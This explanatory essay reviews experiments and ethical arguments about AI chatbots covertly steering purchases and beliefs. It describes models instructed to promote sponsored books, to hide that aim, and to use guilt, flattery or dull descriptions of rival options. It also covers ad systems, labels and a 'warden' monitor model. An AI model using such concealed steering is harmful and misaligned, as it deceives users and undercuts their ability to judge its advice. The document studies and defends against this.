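The main difference from politics is how the conversation starts. In the eight-week political experiment, the assistant had to wait for a suitable subject and then slip in a sentence or two. Someone who asks which earphones to buy has already raised the decision, wants a recommendation and will probably read all of it. Few people are as loyal to an earphone brand as to a political party, and a shopper may buy within minutes, before the influence fades.

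Purchases offer one protection that political opinions don't, because buyers find out whether the earphones they chose are any good. But they don't find out whether a pair the assistant didn't mention would have been better.

### From two products to 5,495 books

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test. Participants chose between two products after talking to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4. The assistant asked what they wanted and subtly pushed one product. The researchers varied which product it pushed and told the assistant not to lie.

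In Werner and colleagues' experiment, which used a hypothetical purchase, about 36% of participants would have switched products if the assistant had pushed the other one. This figure compares two opposite pushes, so if both were equally strong, each would have changed about 18% of choices compared with a neutral assistant. The equivalent gap in Greubel and colleagues' savings-plan experiment was about 53 points (23.6 + 29.3).

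In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers each choose one of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The platform randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Participants used one of five versions of the shop. In the chat versions, one of five leading models searched the catalogue and showed its recommendations in a row that the user could swipe through.

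| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | Put them at the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | Put them first in the row, with their ordinary descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | The model tried to persuade the user to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chat, disclosed | The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
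| Persuasive chat, concealed | The model also had instructions to hide what it was doing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought were promoted. The detection score is the share of those books that were actually sponsored, averaged over all participants. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

The chat format by itself made little difference. The result for neutral chat was 4.4 points higher than for the search page, which could be due to chance. Instructing the models to persuade added another 34 points. The five models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

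Persuasion was probably easier in the experiment than it would be in a real shop, because the books were free and the researchers asked participants not to look up more information online. But the experiment assigned sponsors at random, whereas a real advertiser would try to reach people likely to want its book.

### Did the steering leave people worse off?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had convinced people, because people who had merely given in would have taken the money more often.

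A simpler explanation is that the sponsored books in the chat versions were about as suitable as the others, so participants who took one had no particular reason to value it less. Each search returned the five books that best matched the request, and one of those became the sponsored book. The keep-or-cash test would have been more informative if the sponsored books had been worse or more expensive. The savings experiment did include a worse option, and its chatbot steered many people toward it.

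The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasive versions, which means that roughly one in seven of the people who had wanted a book after a persuasive chat gave it up. The share fell by 3 points in neutral chat and by about 1 point on the search page, though the search page drop could be chance. People may be used to paid placement in search results and hold a chatbot to a higher standard.

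### Noticing the steering

Only 22% of people in the persuasive chat reported any bias, even though the model had no instruction to hide it. But those who did report bias correctly identified which books the model had favoured 80% of the time.

Telling the model to conceal its purpose lowered the share of people who reported bias to 15%. People also chose sponsored options much less often, though still 14 points more than in neutral chat. Without concealment the difference was 34 points, so concealment preserved about 40% of the persuasive effect. Hidden political steering had only about a tenth of the effect of an openly persuasive conversation, but it was also much rarer and briefer.

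People noticed the steering much more often in the earlier experiment with two products, where 61% detected it. A push is probably easier to spot when there is only one alternative. The steering still affected the people who noticed it, but less than it affected the others. Users who know that an assistant is biased don't necessarily know what an unbiased one would have recommended.

### What disclosure changed

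Disclosing the promotion had surprisingly little effect. More than half of the participants in the disclosed version chose a promoted book, even though they had read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products and saw "Sponsored" next to those books.

The drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant. The margin of error, calculated from the study's standard errors, runs from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so disclosure may have reduced the 34-point effect somewhat but can't have removed most of it. The comparison is slightly weaker than one within a single experiment, because the researchers tested the disclosed and undisclosed versions about two weeks apart, on separately recruited people.

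Oddly, the detection score reached only 35% when the sponsored books carried a label. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with the chatbot's advice. Another possibility is that some participants saw the labels but didn't regard open promotion as "bias", in which case the score understates what they knew.

Sponsorship labels are easier to act on in a search page, where the advertisement is a separate item that the user can skip. In the persuasive chat, the label was attached to one book, but the model that promoted that book also described all the others. The models occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

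### Underselling the alternatives

To find out how the models persuaded people, the researchers compared descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books within the same conversation. In the persuasive chat, the models almost always used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books, and described them in 67 more words on average. Unsponsored books were more likely to get caveats (by 55 percentage points) or a perfunctory description (by 42 points). The models rarely made up claims.

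Praise for the sponsored book was so common that it couldn't explain why some users chose that book and others didn't. The best predictors of a sponsored choice were the caveats and flat descriptions given to the other books, followed by tailoring the pitch to the user. This doesn't prove that describing the other books less favorably caused the choices, because the models chose their tactics during each conversation and may have given more one-sided replies to users who already sounded keen on the sponsored book.

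The same method would work for the savings account in the money-management app. The assistant could explain at length how the sponsored account suits someone with £150 a month to save, then add that a rival account "may have conditions". Both statements could be true, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct.

The concealed version was harder to detect largely because it did less of this and treated the alternatives more fairly. The gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and the extra length of sponsored descriptions fell from 67 words to 29. Once the researchers adjusted for tactics and wording, the 20-point difference in choices between the two versions almost disappeared.

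The language about sponsored books was less analytical than that about other books, whereas in the political experiments models did best by supplying facts. But longer descriptions contain more information, so the amount of information may matter in both settings.

### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied advice about money, careers, health, privacy and relationships, which are more serious matters than choosing a free novel. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain picked an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns.

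Some participants got an assistant with a harmful hidden incentive, such as making a lonely user more dependent on it or getting someone to invest more. Others got one with a hidden incentive meant to benefit people, and a control group got an ordinary assistant. The assistants with hidden incentives also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt or flattery. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, such as that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial.

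The average change was 15.8 points, but this isn't comparable to the 13 points that leading models achieve in political persuasion, because it counts movement in either direction and includes the control group. If one person's rating rises by 16 points and another's falls by 16, the average change on this measure is 16, even though their average rating is the same as before. The median change, taking direction into account, was close to zero.

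Comparing the incentives gives better evidence of steering. A harmful incentive doubled the odds that a participant would move toward the harmful belief. Shen and colleagues describe this as "twice as likely", which overstates the effect because odds are not probabilities. If 40% of people would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds would raise the share to about 57%, not the 80% that "twice as likely" implies.

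Whether that shift in belief was harmful depends on the statement. One of the "harmful" beliefs was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, and a person might reasonably agree more with that after a helpful conversation. The study measured beliefs immediately after the conversation and didn't test whether anyone went on to invest money or confide in a chatbot.

### Could a model tell whether it was working?

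Shen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict how far each person's belief would change. They gave four models the transcript, the statement and the person's initial rating, and asked for the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, but its predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (0.46² ≈ 0.21).

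Predicting that nobody would change their mind gives an average error of about 15.8 points, which is the size of the average change. GPT-4o did only slightly better, with an average error of 14.3 points, and the other three models did about as well as that guess or slightly worse. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little difference.

These results add to the doubts about Rosenberg's comparison of a chatbot to a thermostat, since the models had access to the whole conversation and still couldn't gauge its effect well. Newer models may do better than the older ones tested.

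### Do manipulative tactics work better?

The available evidence suggests that a model that uses more manipulative tactics doesn't necessarily have more influence. If so, developers can't test a model's influence just by counting the tactics in transcripts, and they still need expensive experiments with people.

The largest study is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and rated their view before and after learning more about it. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three sources:

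- In the explicit version, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- In the non-explicit version, it had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- The control group read a set of cards that also favoured one side.

Participants then had a chance to act. In the investment task, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one. They then had what they believed was a chance to stake part of a real bonus on that strategy. In the health task, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement that was in fact fictitious. In the policy task, they could sign a petition and make a donation.

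Another model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies in the explicit version, where the chatbot was told to use these tactics, and in 8.8% of replies in the non-explicit version, where it wasn't.

The results for participants don't show a similar gap.

| Subject | AI compared with the cards | Effect of explicit instructions to manipulate |
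|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more beliefs and persuaded more people to sign; no clear effect on donations | None detected |
| Investment | Both versions changed more beliefs and led more people to stake their bonus | Strengthened more existing views, but no detectable difference in reversed views or money staked |
| Health | Explicit version reversed more views; non-explicit version strengthened fewer existing views | Reversed more views; no clear effect on actions |

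The policy results are the clearest because the researchers measured both tactics and outcomes there. The version with explicit instructions used far more manipulation, with no detectable gain. Explicit instructions sometimes helped elsewhere, so the policy results don't show that manipulation never works.

Results also varied by tactic. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. None of the tactics was significantly related to what people did. These are correlations, and a model might turn to fear or guilt after its first arguments had failed, which would make those tactics look less effective than they are.

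Shen and colleagues found a similar split when they ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion on their own conversation data. Eight of the nine scores had almost no relationship with how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the assistant was, had a correlation of only 0.14. However, their measure of change ignores direction, so it is a poor guide to whether people's beliefs moved the way the assistant was steering them.

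### Why the two measures come apart

One reason is that a model can persuade without manipulating. Both of the DeepMind team's AI versions could answer questions and give reasons, and the team's measure of influence includes people who changed their minds because of a sound argument. If most of the influence came from such arguments, adding threats and guilt would make little difference.

The list of tactics may also leave out the ones that matter. None of the eight cues covers giving a rival product a short, dull description, yet that was one of the best predictors of sponsored choices in the bookshop. A chatbot could pass a test for appeals to guilt, fear and false urgency and still steer most customers toward a sponsor.

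The counts are also rough. The model's cue labels matched those of experts on about 95% of clear examples, but matched those of human judges on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. A mild warning and a frightening one also count the same.

Influence in one setting also did not predict influence in another. Akbulut and colleagues found that the AI had the most effect on investment decisions and the least on health decisions. This may partly be because the comparison group's health cards imitated reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive. Participants also rated the model as more repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because its safeguards made it cautious.

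Results in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to commit money in the health and policy tasks, but the conversations strengthened fewer of their existing beliefs. A company that tested its model only on Americans, or measured only attitudes, could therefore misjudge the model's effect elsewhere.

### The "intention economy"

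The experiments show what a chatbot can do with a commercial objective. Whether companies will give it one depends partly on how they make money. Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, of the University of Cambridge, argue in *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024) that AI companies will have strong reasons to give chatbots commercial objectives.

Social media companies sell access to people's attention, and Chaudhary and Penn expect a new market in signals of what people intend to do, from booking a hotel to choosing a candidate. People describe their plans to a chatbot in more detail than they would to a search engine, and the chatbot can ask for missing details. It can also change those plans during the conversation. In one of their examples, an assistant remembers that a user feels overworked and offers to book a cinema ticket discussed earlier. If cinemas could bid for that suggestion, they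 would be buying influence over a decision the user had not yet made.

This combines two predictions. The first is that companies will use conversations to find out what people want and sell advertisers the chance to respond. The second is that they will let advertisers shape what the assistant says. Chaudhary and Penn based both predictions largely on technology companies' research and public statements. ChatGPT now carries advertising, so each can be checked separately against a real product.

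### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), logged-in adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan would see ads, while people on more expensive plans would not. Free users could opt out if they accepted fewer messages a day.

Advertising in ChatGPT grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the number of advertisers in late August as 20,000. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the advertisements were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

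The first prediction has largely come true. In an August announcement, OpenAI described ChatGPT to advertisers as the place "where decisions take shape". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the advertising system finds possible ads by turning the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, and a language model also reads the chat and suggests ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that the system infers what the user wants over several turns and runs auctions for the ad space.

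Advertisers can also send back data on what customers did next. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer attributed to ChatGPT than its average for paid search. That figure comes from a measurement company working with OpenAI, and some of the customers attributed to ChatGPT might have signed up anyway.

OpenAI sells advertisers space next to the conversation, though, not the conversation itself. The company says it keeps chats private from advertisers, so an advertiser can pay to reach someone planning a renovation without receiving a record of what that person said. It also says it keeps ads out of conversations that are sensitive or in which the user is emotionally vulnerable.

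Contrary to the second prediction, OpenAI's rules state that advertisements are clearly labelled and separate from ChatGPT's answers, and do not influence them. The technical design is consistent with this, since the advertising system runs separately from the one that writes replies, and a failure in one does not delay the other. If OpenAI follows these rules, the versions of the bookshop most like ChatGPT are the search page and the neutral chat, where sponsorship had little effect on choices.

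Users have to take the rule largely on trust. Separate systems prevent an advertiser from inserting a sentence into a reply, but they don't show what OpenAI rewards when it trains the model. A conversation in which someone compares products is worth more to an advertising business than one about algebra, and the user's answer to a closing question such as "What's your budget?" helps the system choose what to advertise. OpenAI therefore now has an incentive to train ChatGPT to ask such questions, though there is no evidence that it does so for this reason.

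### When the advertisement talks back

In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", a newer format that brings advertising closer to the persuasive chat. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. ChatGPT's own answers can therefore stay independent even though another chatbot in the same app acts on the seller's behalf.

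The closest experimental evidence comes from the version of the bookshop experiment that disclosed sponsorship, in which 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book. A Sponsored Agent might have less influence, because the user has clicked on an advertisement and presumably knows whose agent it is, whereas the bookshop's assistant appeared to be comparing books on the shopper's behalf. But it might have more, because people who click are already interested and the agent can answer their objections at whatever length they like.

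OpenAI's promise about independent answers concerns advertising in ChatGPT, but much of the steering described here would need no advertisements. A retailer can tell the model in its own app to favour the products with the highest margins. Meta plans to take a cut of transactions, which could give it a reason to do the same with Muse.

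## When is steering a conversation wrong?

If the usual argument against hidden steering is sound, such steering is wrong even when it changes nobody's mind. The small effect in the eight-week experiment therefore doesn't settle whether an operator may do the same thing to its customers, who haven't agreed to take part in a study. The argument has three premises:

1. A person's beliefs and choices should answer to reasons that the person can assess.
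2. Hidden steering prevents people from assessing some of those reasons.
3. Preventing people from doing so wrongs them.

It follows that hidden steering wrongs the user even if the resulting belief is true and the outcome is good.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is too strict if taken literally. Most people can't assess the evidence behind the dose on a medicine bottle, so they trust a pharmacist. But they can consider whether the pharmacist is qualified or has a motive to mislead them. A weaker premise is enough for the argument: people should be able to assess either the reasons or the source.

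Reasons can also include emotions. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised 2026), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that a graphic picture of the dangers of smoking isn't obviously manipulative, even if it tells viewers nothing new.

The second premise is true of some steering but not all. A user can read the budgeting assistant's argument for basic income and reject it, but a user who knew that the assistant had instructions to argue for that side would have reason to wonder what it left out. This matters more when the user relies on the assistant's judgment. Someone choosing from thousands of books can't check whether the assistant passed over a better one. Sponsorship mattered to some shoppers in the bookshop experiment, who gave up a book they had wanted once they learned which ones were sponsored.

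Philosophers disagree most about the third premise. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation doesn't deprive people of choice, since it usually relies on them to choose, and that people who value their autonomy wouldn't reject all of it. Courtship, for example, often involves some manipulation. Defenders of the premise can reply that false information makes people less able to achieve their own aims, even if they still choose. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Users might have a right to honest advice from a product that presents itself as an assistant, but that right would need its own defence.

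Some manipulation even seems to support autonomy. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner, and a friend manipulates her into not going back. Many people would think the friend was justified but would still have preferred an honest way of helping. This fits the view that manipulation is "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, though other considerations can outweigh that reason. Massimo Renzo explains that the reason remains even when the manipulator means well, because someone who manipulates you toward your own goal still takes away your freedom to decide whether and how to pursue it.

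The easiest conclusion to defend is the weaker one that hidden steering needs a justification, and that a good outcome is not enough to justify it if an honest method would also have achieved that outcome.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits the influence of an undisclosed sponsor well, but it fits nagging and guilt trips badly because the target can hardly miss them. Other philosophers say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding their intention either.

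Other accounts focus on how the influence affects reasoning. One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, but few real tactics work that way. Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Someone's attention can also fall short, if they dwell on something that matters less to the choice. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover pressure, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, as when a parent buys a phone while still thinking it a bad idea.

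A third approach is to judge influence by the harm it causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people, if any, believe manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target, since people also object to being manipulated for their own good. Harm can still make manipulation worse.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between harm caused by the process of persuasion and harm caused by its outcome. Manipulation always causes process harm because it interferes with a person's ability to decide. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still lead to a harmful outcome, as when someone follows sound advice to eat more healthily and then develops an eating disorder. Outcomes are also hard to predict, since advice to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight.

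Anyone who judges outcomes has to decide what is good for other people. Sarah Skwire criticised the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller for being too quick to see manipulation when consumers made choices that the two men considered irrational. She thought this showed their contempt for people poorer than themselves.

Process harm and outcome harm are both difficult to measure. Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically cause real harm in their experiments with Gemini, so they used the frequency of manipulative cues as a stand-in for process harm, and changes in belief or behavior as a stand-in for outcome harm. The second measure is imperfect because a change of mind may be an improvement. They found that more cues didn't reliably produce more influence, which is a practical reason to check for both kinds of harm.

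### Four test cases

| Case | Is the influence hidden? | Does it corrupt reasoning? | Does it harm the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor withholds an answer and asks a leading question | No | No | Usually not |
| A health coach the user asked for uses guilt to get them to exercise | No | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Depends on the user |
| An assistant recommends the best savings account but doesn't disclose that the provider pays the operator | Yes | Disputed | No |
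| A chatbot openly argues for a policy with true claims, too fast for the user to check | No | Possibly | Depends on what the user does next |

The tutor does nothing wrong under any of the accounts, because the student can see that it is withholding the answer. But suppose the student asks whether the tutor knows the answer, and it says no to keep them trying. The tutor is now hiding something and has given the student a false belief. If the student learns more as a result, the lie is wrong under every account except the harm account.

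The health coach is different because the user chose the goal. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people willingly seek this kind of persuasion to lose weight or learn a skill. But asking for encouragement doesn't mean accepting every method. On Noggle's account, a coach that makes someone feel terrible about one missed run is manipulating them, even if the run would have done them good. A user who specifically asked for guilt trips would have much less reason to complain. Marcia Baron and others think the usual presumption against manipulation doesn't hold in some settings, such as games that depend on misdirection.

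The sponsored account is the hardest case for a test based on harm, because the user gets the best account available. Theories based on reasoning also disagree about it. Everything the assistant says about the account may be true, so the user's only false belief may be that the recommendation is impartial. That belief should count as a mistake if the user relied on it instead of comparing accounts. If the user compared the rates and reached the same conclusion on their own, the hidden payment made little difference to their reasoning.

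Naming the sponsor might not fix this. Alan Strudler suggests that influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. In the bookshop experiment, disclosing the promotion made little difference to what people chose, so ignorance of the sponsorship probably wasn't the main reason the steering worked. But the labels didn't mention that the assistant was giving rival books dull descriptions, so shoppers still didn't know how it was steering them.

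The flood of true claims is the opposite case, since the aim is open but the content is hard for the user to check. Models appear to persuade partly by making many claims, so this is a realistic worry. El-Sayed and colleagues say that an argument in a language or terminology the audience can't understand is closer to manipulation than to rational persuasion. A flood of claims is only partly similar, because the user can understand each sentence and reread it.

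How the chatbot selected the claims probably matters more than the speed. If they fairly represent the evidence, the user may reach a sound conclusion without checking each one. If they all support one side, the user may wrongly infer from their number that there is little to say for the other, even though every claim is true.

### When nobody intended it

All four cases are easier to judge if someone chose the objective. A companion app that begs users to stay may have learned this from training that rewarded longer sessions. Philosophers disagree about whether a system with no intentions can manipulate anyone.

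Michael Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer uses a method without regard for whether it shows people good reasons to do what the influencer wants. On a related view, a system can be manipulative because its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it. Under either view, a developer would be answerable for rewarding longer sessions without checking how the model achieved them. These views fit chatbots better than requiring proof that someone planned the manipulation, since a harmful tactic can emerge from training without anyone planning it.

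### "No reply is neutral"

Defenders of steering can object that every reply influences the user. A surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and even a surgeon who gives both figures must put one first. Likewise, a budgeting assistant has to list some savings account first. If influence is unavoidable, it may seem no worse to choose its direction deliberately.

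The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival will be late for an interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what he did.

The reply is a good objection to deliberate steering, but it doesn't identify a neutral alternative. Removing the operator's objective won't necessarily make an assistant impartial, because its training may also have biased it. A more practical test is whether the assistant could tell the user its real reason for choosing one presentation over another. For example, it could say that it listed an account first because that account pays the highest rate. If the real reason was that the provider paid for the position, saying so would reveal the hidden steering.

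### "Human advisers steer people too"

Rosenberg considers the objection that salespeople already read customers' emotions and adjust their pitch. He replies that AI systems will be far more perceptive, even detecting changes in facial blood flow, but the experiments described earlier give limited support for this claim. His reply also wouldn't explain why it is wrong for an ordinary text chatbot to hide a sponsor.

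Human advisers also do wrong when they hide a commission, but chatbots differ from them in three ways that might make steering worse.

Scale increases the stakes of steering. An operator can put the same bias into millions of conversations, and El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people don't review most of them. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. But scale doesn't explain why steering any one conversation is wrong.

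When many people get advice from a single supplier, the errors can all point the same way. Suppose 100 human advisers each push one of ten funds, with ten advisers behind each fund. They may mislead many clients, but no fund gains an advantage overall. A single assistant serving the same clients could push them all toward one fund. Clients could ask a second assistant, but they would first have to suspect a problem, and asking would help only if the second assistant didn't share the bias.

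The third difference is that the user may not know whom the chatbot is working for. A car buyer knows that the salesperson works for the dealer and can treat the advice accordingly. Patricia Greenspan argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and those terms vary. Customers expect a sales pitch from a salesperson, while people who consult an assistant expect help with their own aims. This third difference is the best answer to the objection because it explains what the user can't assess, but it doesn't apply to a chatbot that openly argues for a known sponsor.

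### "Steering can correct false beliefs"

Chatbots have reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, so an assistant might do some good by secretly steering users toward the truth. In an emergency, the benefit of manipulating someone could outweigh the wrong. For example, most people would probably accept an interrogator manipulating a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The justification is much weaker if an honest method would also work.

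The conspiracy experiments suggest that a model can debunk a theory without using falsehoods. They don't show whether it can do so without secrecy, because a chatbot can make accurate arguments without disclosing its aim. Secret correction also depends on the operator being right. If the operator is wrong, users are less likely to notice, because they don't know that anyone is trying to change their minds.

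### Judging proactive systems by more than success

*Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational Agents* offers a constructive proposal. Deng and colleagues argue that designers should judge proactive systems on three qualities:

- Intelligence is the ability to anticipate how a task will develop and plan ahead.
- Adaptivity is the ability to adjust the timing and pace of interventions to the user's needs, and to recognise the system's own limits.
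- Civility is respect for the user's physical, mental and social boundaries, and for general ethical standards.

Rating a system high or low on each of the three qualities gives eight types. A "Sage" rates high on all three. An "Opponent" plans and adapts well but may cross the user's boundaries, as a negotiating system does when it tries to make the other side feel guilty.

Measuring user satisfaction is an improvement on counting how often a system reaches its goal. When Deng and colleagues compared ways of building an emotional-support chatbot, the method with the highest success rate (88%) scored lower on estimated user satisfaction (4.09) than one that succeeded 80% of the time (4.35).

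However, Deng and colleagues' measures of civility would miss much of the steering described here. They scored four of its five components with software that looks for toxic language, threats, insults and attacks on identity. An assistant that politely recommended a secret sponsor's account could get an excellent score. Deng and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and say human judgment is still the most effective way to assess civility.

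The proposal also leaves open whose goals should count. Deng and colleagues criticise systems that push whatever the seller chooses, because users may lose trust if they feel profit comes first. This concern about trust gives a seller little reason to stop if users never find out. They suggest selecting a target that suits the user from a set of items for promotion. In the money-management app, the assistant would then pick the most suitable of the sponsored accounts. But it would still leave out a better account from a provider that hadn't paid, and promote an account to someone who would do better to pay off a debt.

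The question is harder when the system works for someone other than the person it is talking to. Fliggy's negotiator, for example, presses hotel managers for lower prices on the travel company's behalf. Deng and colleagues want such a system to be polite and avoid humiliating or provoking the manager. They don't say how much weight it should give the manager's interest in a higher price.

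## What can detect or limit steering?

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do cuts its persuasive effect by about half, but telling them only that it is an AI, which European law now requires, makes almost no difference. Users can also get advice from a second AI that watches the conversation, outsiders can test chatbots for signs of steering, and developers and governments can forbid it. All of these measures work better against frequent or suspected steering than against an occasional remark in an ordinary conversation.

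### Labels and warnings

Several recent experiments tested what happens when people learn something about the chatbot before or while it tries to influence them.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a policy argument written by GPT-4o and told some of them that an AI had written it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) put an AI label on live conversations in which a chatbot tried to persuade British adults. One group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

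In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a more general warning on 3,208 Americans: people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and the models may emphasise one side of an issue. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some participants that ChatGPT had learned from sources favouring the party they opposed. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warned people that a chatbot might flatter them.

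| What people learned | Change in the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|
| An AI wrote this argument | None detected |
| You are talking to an AI | None detected |
| You are talking to an AI, and these are its instructions | Down 50% |
| Language models can be prompted to persuade | Down 46% |
| This chatbot is biased against your party | Down 28% |
| This chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong | No reliable change |

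AI labels probably fail because people already know they are talking to an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of people in every group knew this, including those who saw no label. When people saw the chatbot's instructions, which did give them new information, the average shift in opinion fell from 12.6 points to 6.3, and they argued back more. They also supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot, which gives campaigns a reason not to disclose the instructions voluntarily.

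A school or a newspaper could deliver the general warning without the operator's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand found that also telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference. But their participants read the warning just before a political conversation. Nobody has shown that it still works weeks later, or that it helps someone notice a sentence about basic income in a conversation about a car loan.

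A warning can also make people resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot had instructions to stay truthful while correcting economic beliefs that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among people who saw the strongest message about bias, 22% completely reversed their view, compared with 34% of those who saw no message. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in general trust in AI, but they didn't test whether warned users also resist accurate corrections.

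Flattery seems harder to guard against than argument. Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as justified. A warning lowered their trust in the chatbot, but they remained just as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship. They also felt just as understood and cared for, and flattery may work through those feelings. A warning label might therefore do little for someone attached to a companion app. "Sponsored" labels also had little effect in the bookshop experiment.

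Familiarity with AI may not help much. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on the assistant more, although they didn't trust it more.

### A second model that advises the user

A warning given in advance can't identify which sentence the user should doubt. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second language model that reads the conversation as it happens and privately advises the user when it detects manipulation. The warden can't block or rewrite anything, so the user still decides whether to follow its advice.

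In the study, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's help: which candidate to hire, which business strategy to present, which fund to invest in, and how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. Half the design compared participants who had a warden throughout with participants who never had one.

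People's choices matched the hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop was 45 percentage points for the investment and 19 for hiring, though the hiring drop could have been due to chance. The 65.4% overstates how often the assistant changed a decision, because some people would have picked the worse option anyway. The 35-point drop is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the warden at random.

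The warden also raised false alarms about honest assistants, and the share of people who made the appropriate choice with an honest assistant fell by 8.6 percentage points. In conversations about hiring, for example, it too often flagged discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. Some of the caution was harmless, because people who declined to give the coding assistant access to a whole folder usually offered it the particular files it needed.

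Whether the warden is worth using depends on how common steering is. If wrong decisions are equally harmful with or without a hidden goal, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about one conversation in five involves a hidden goal (8.6 ÷ (35.0 + 8.6) = 0.20). Half of the conversations in the experiment did, but the share is probably much lower in everyday use. A warden would therefore need to raise far fewer false alarms, or users could turn it on only for important decisions.

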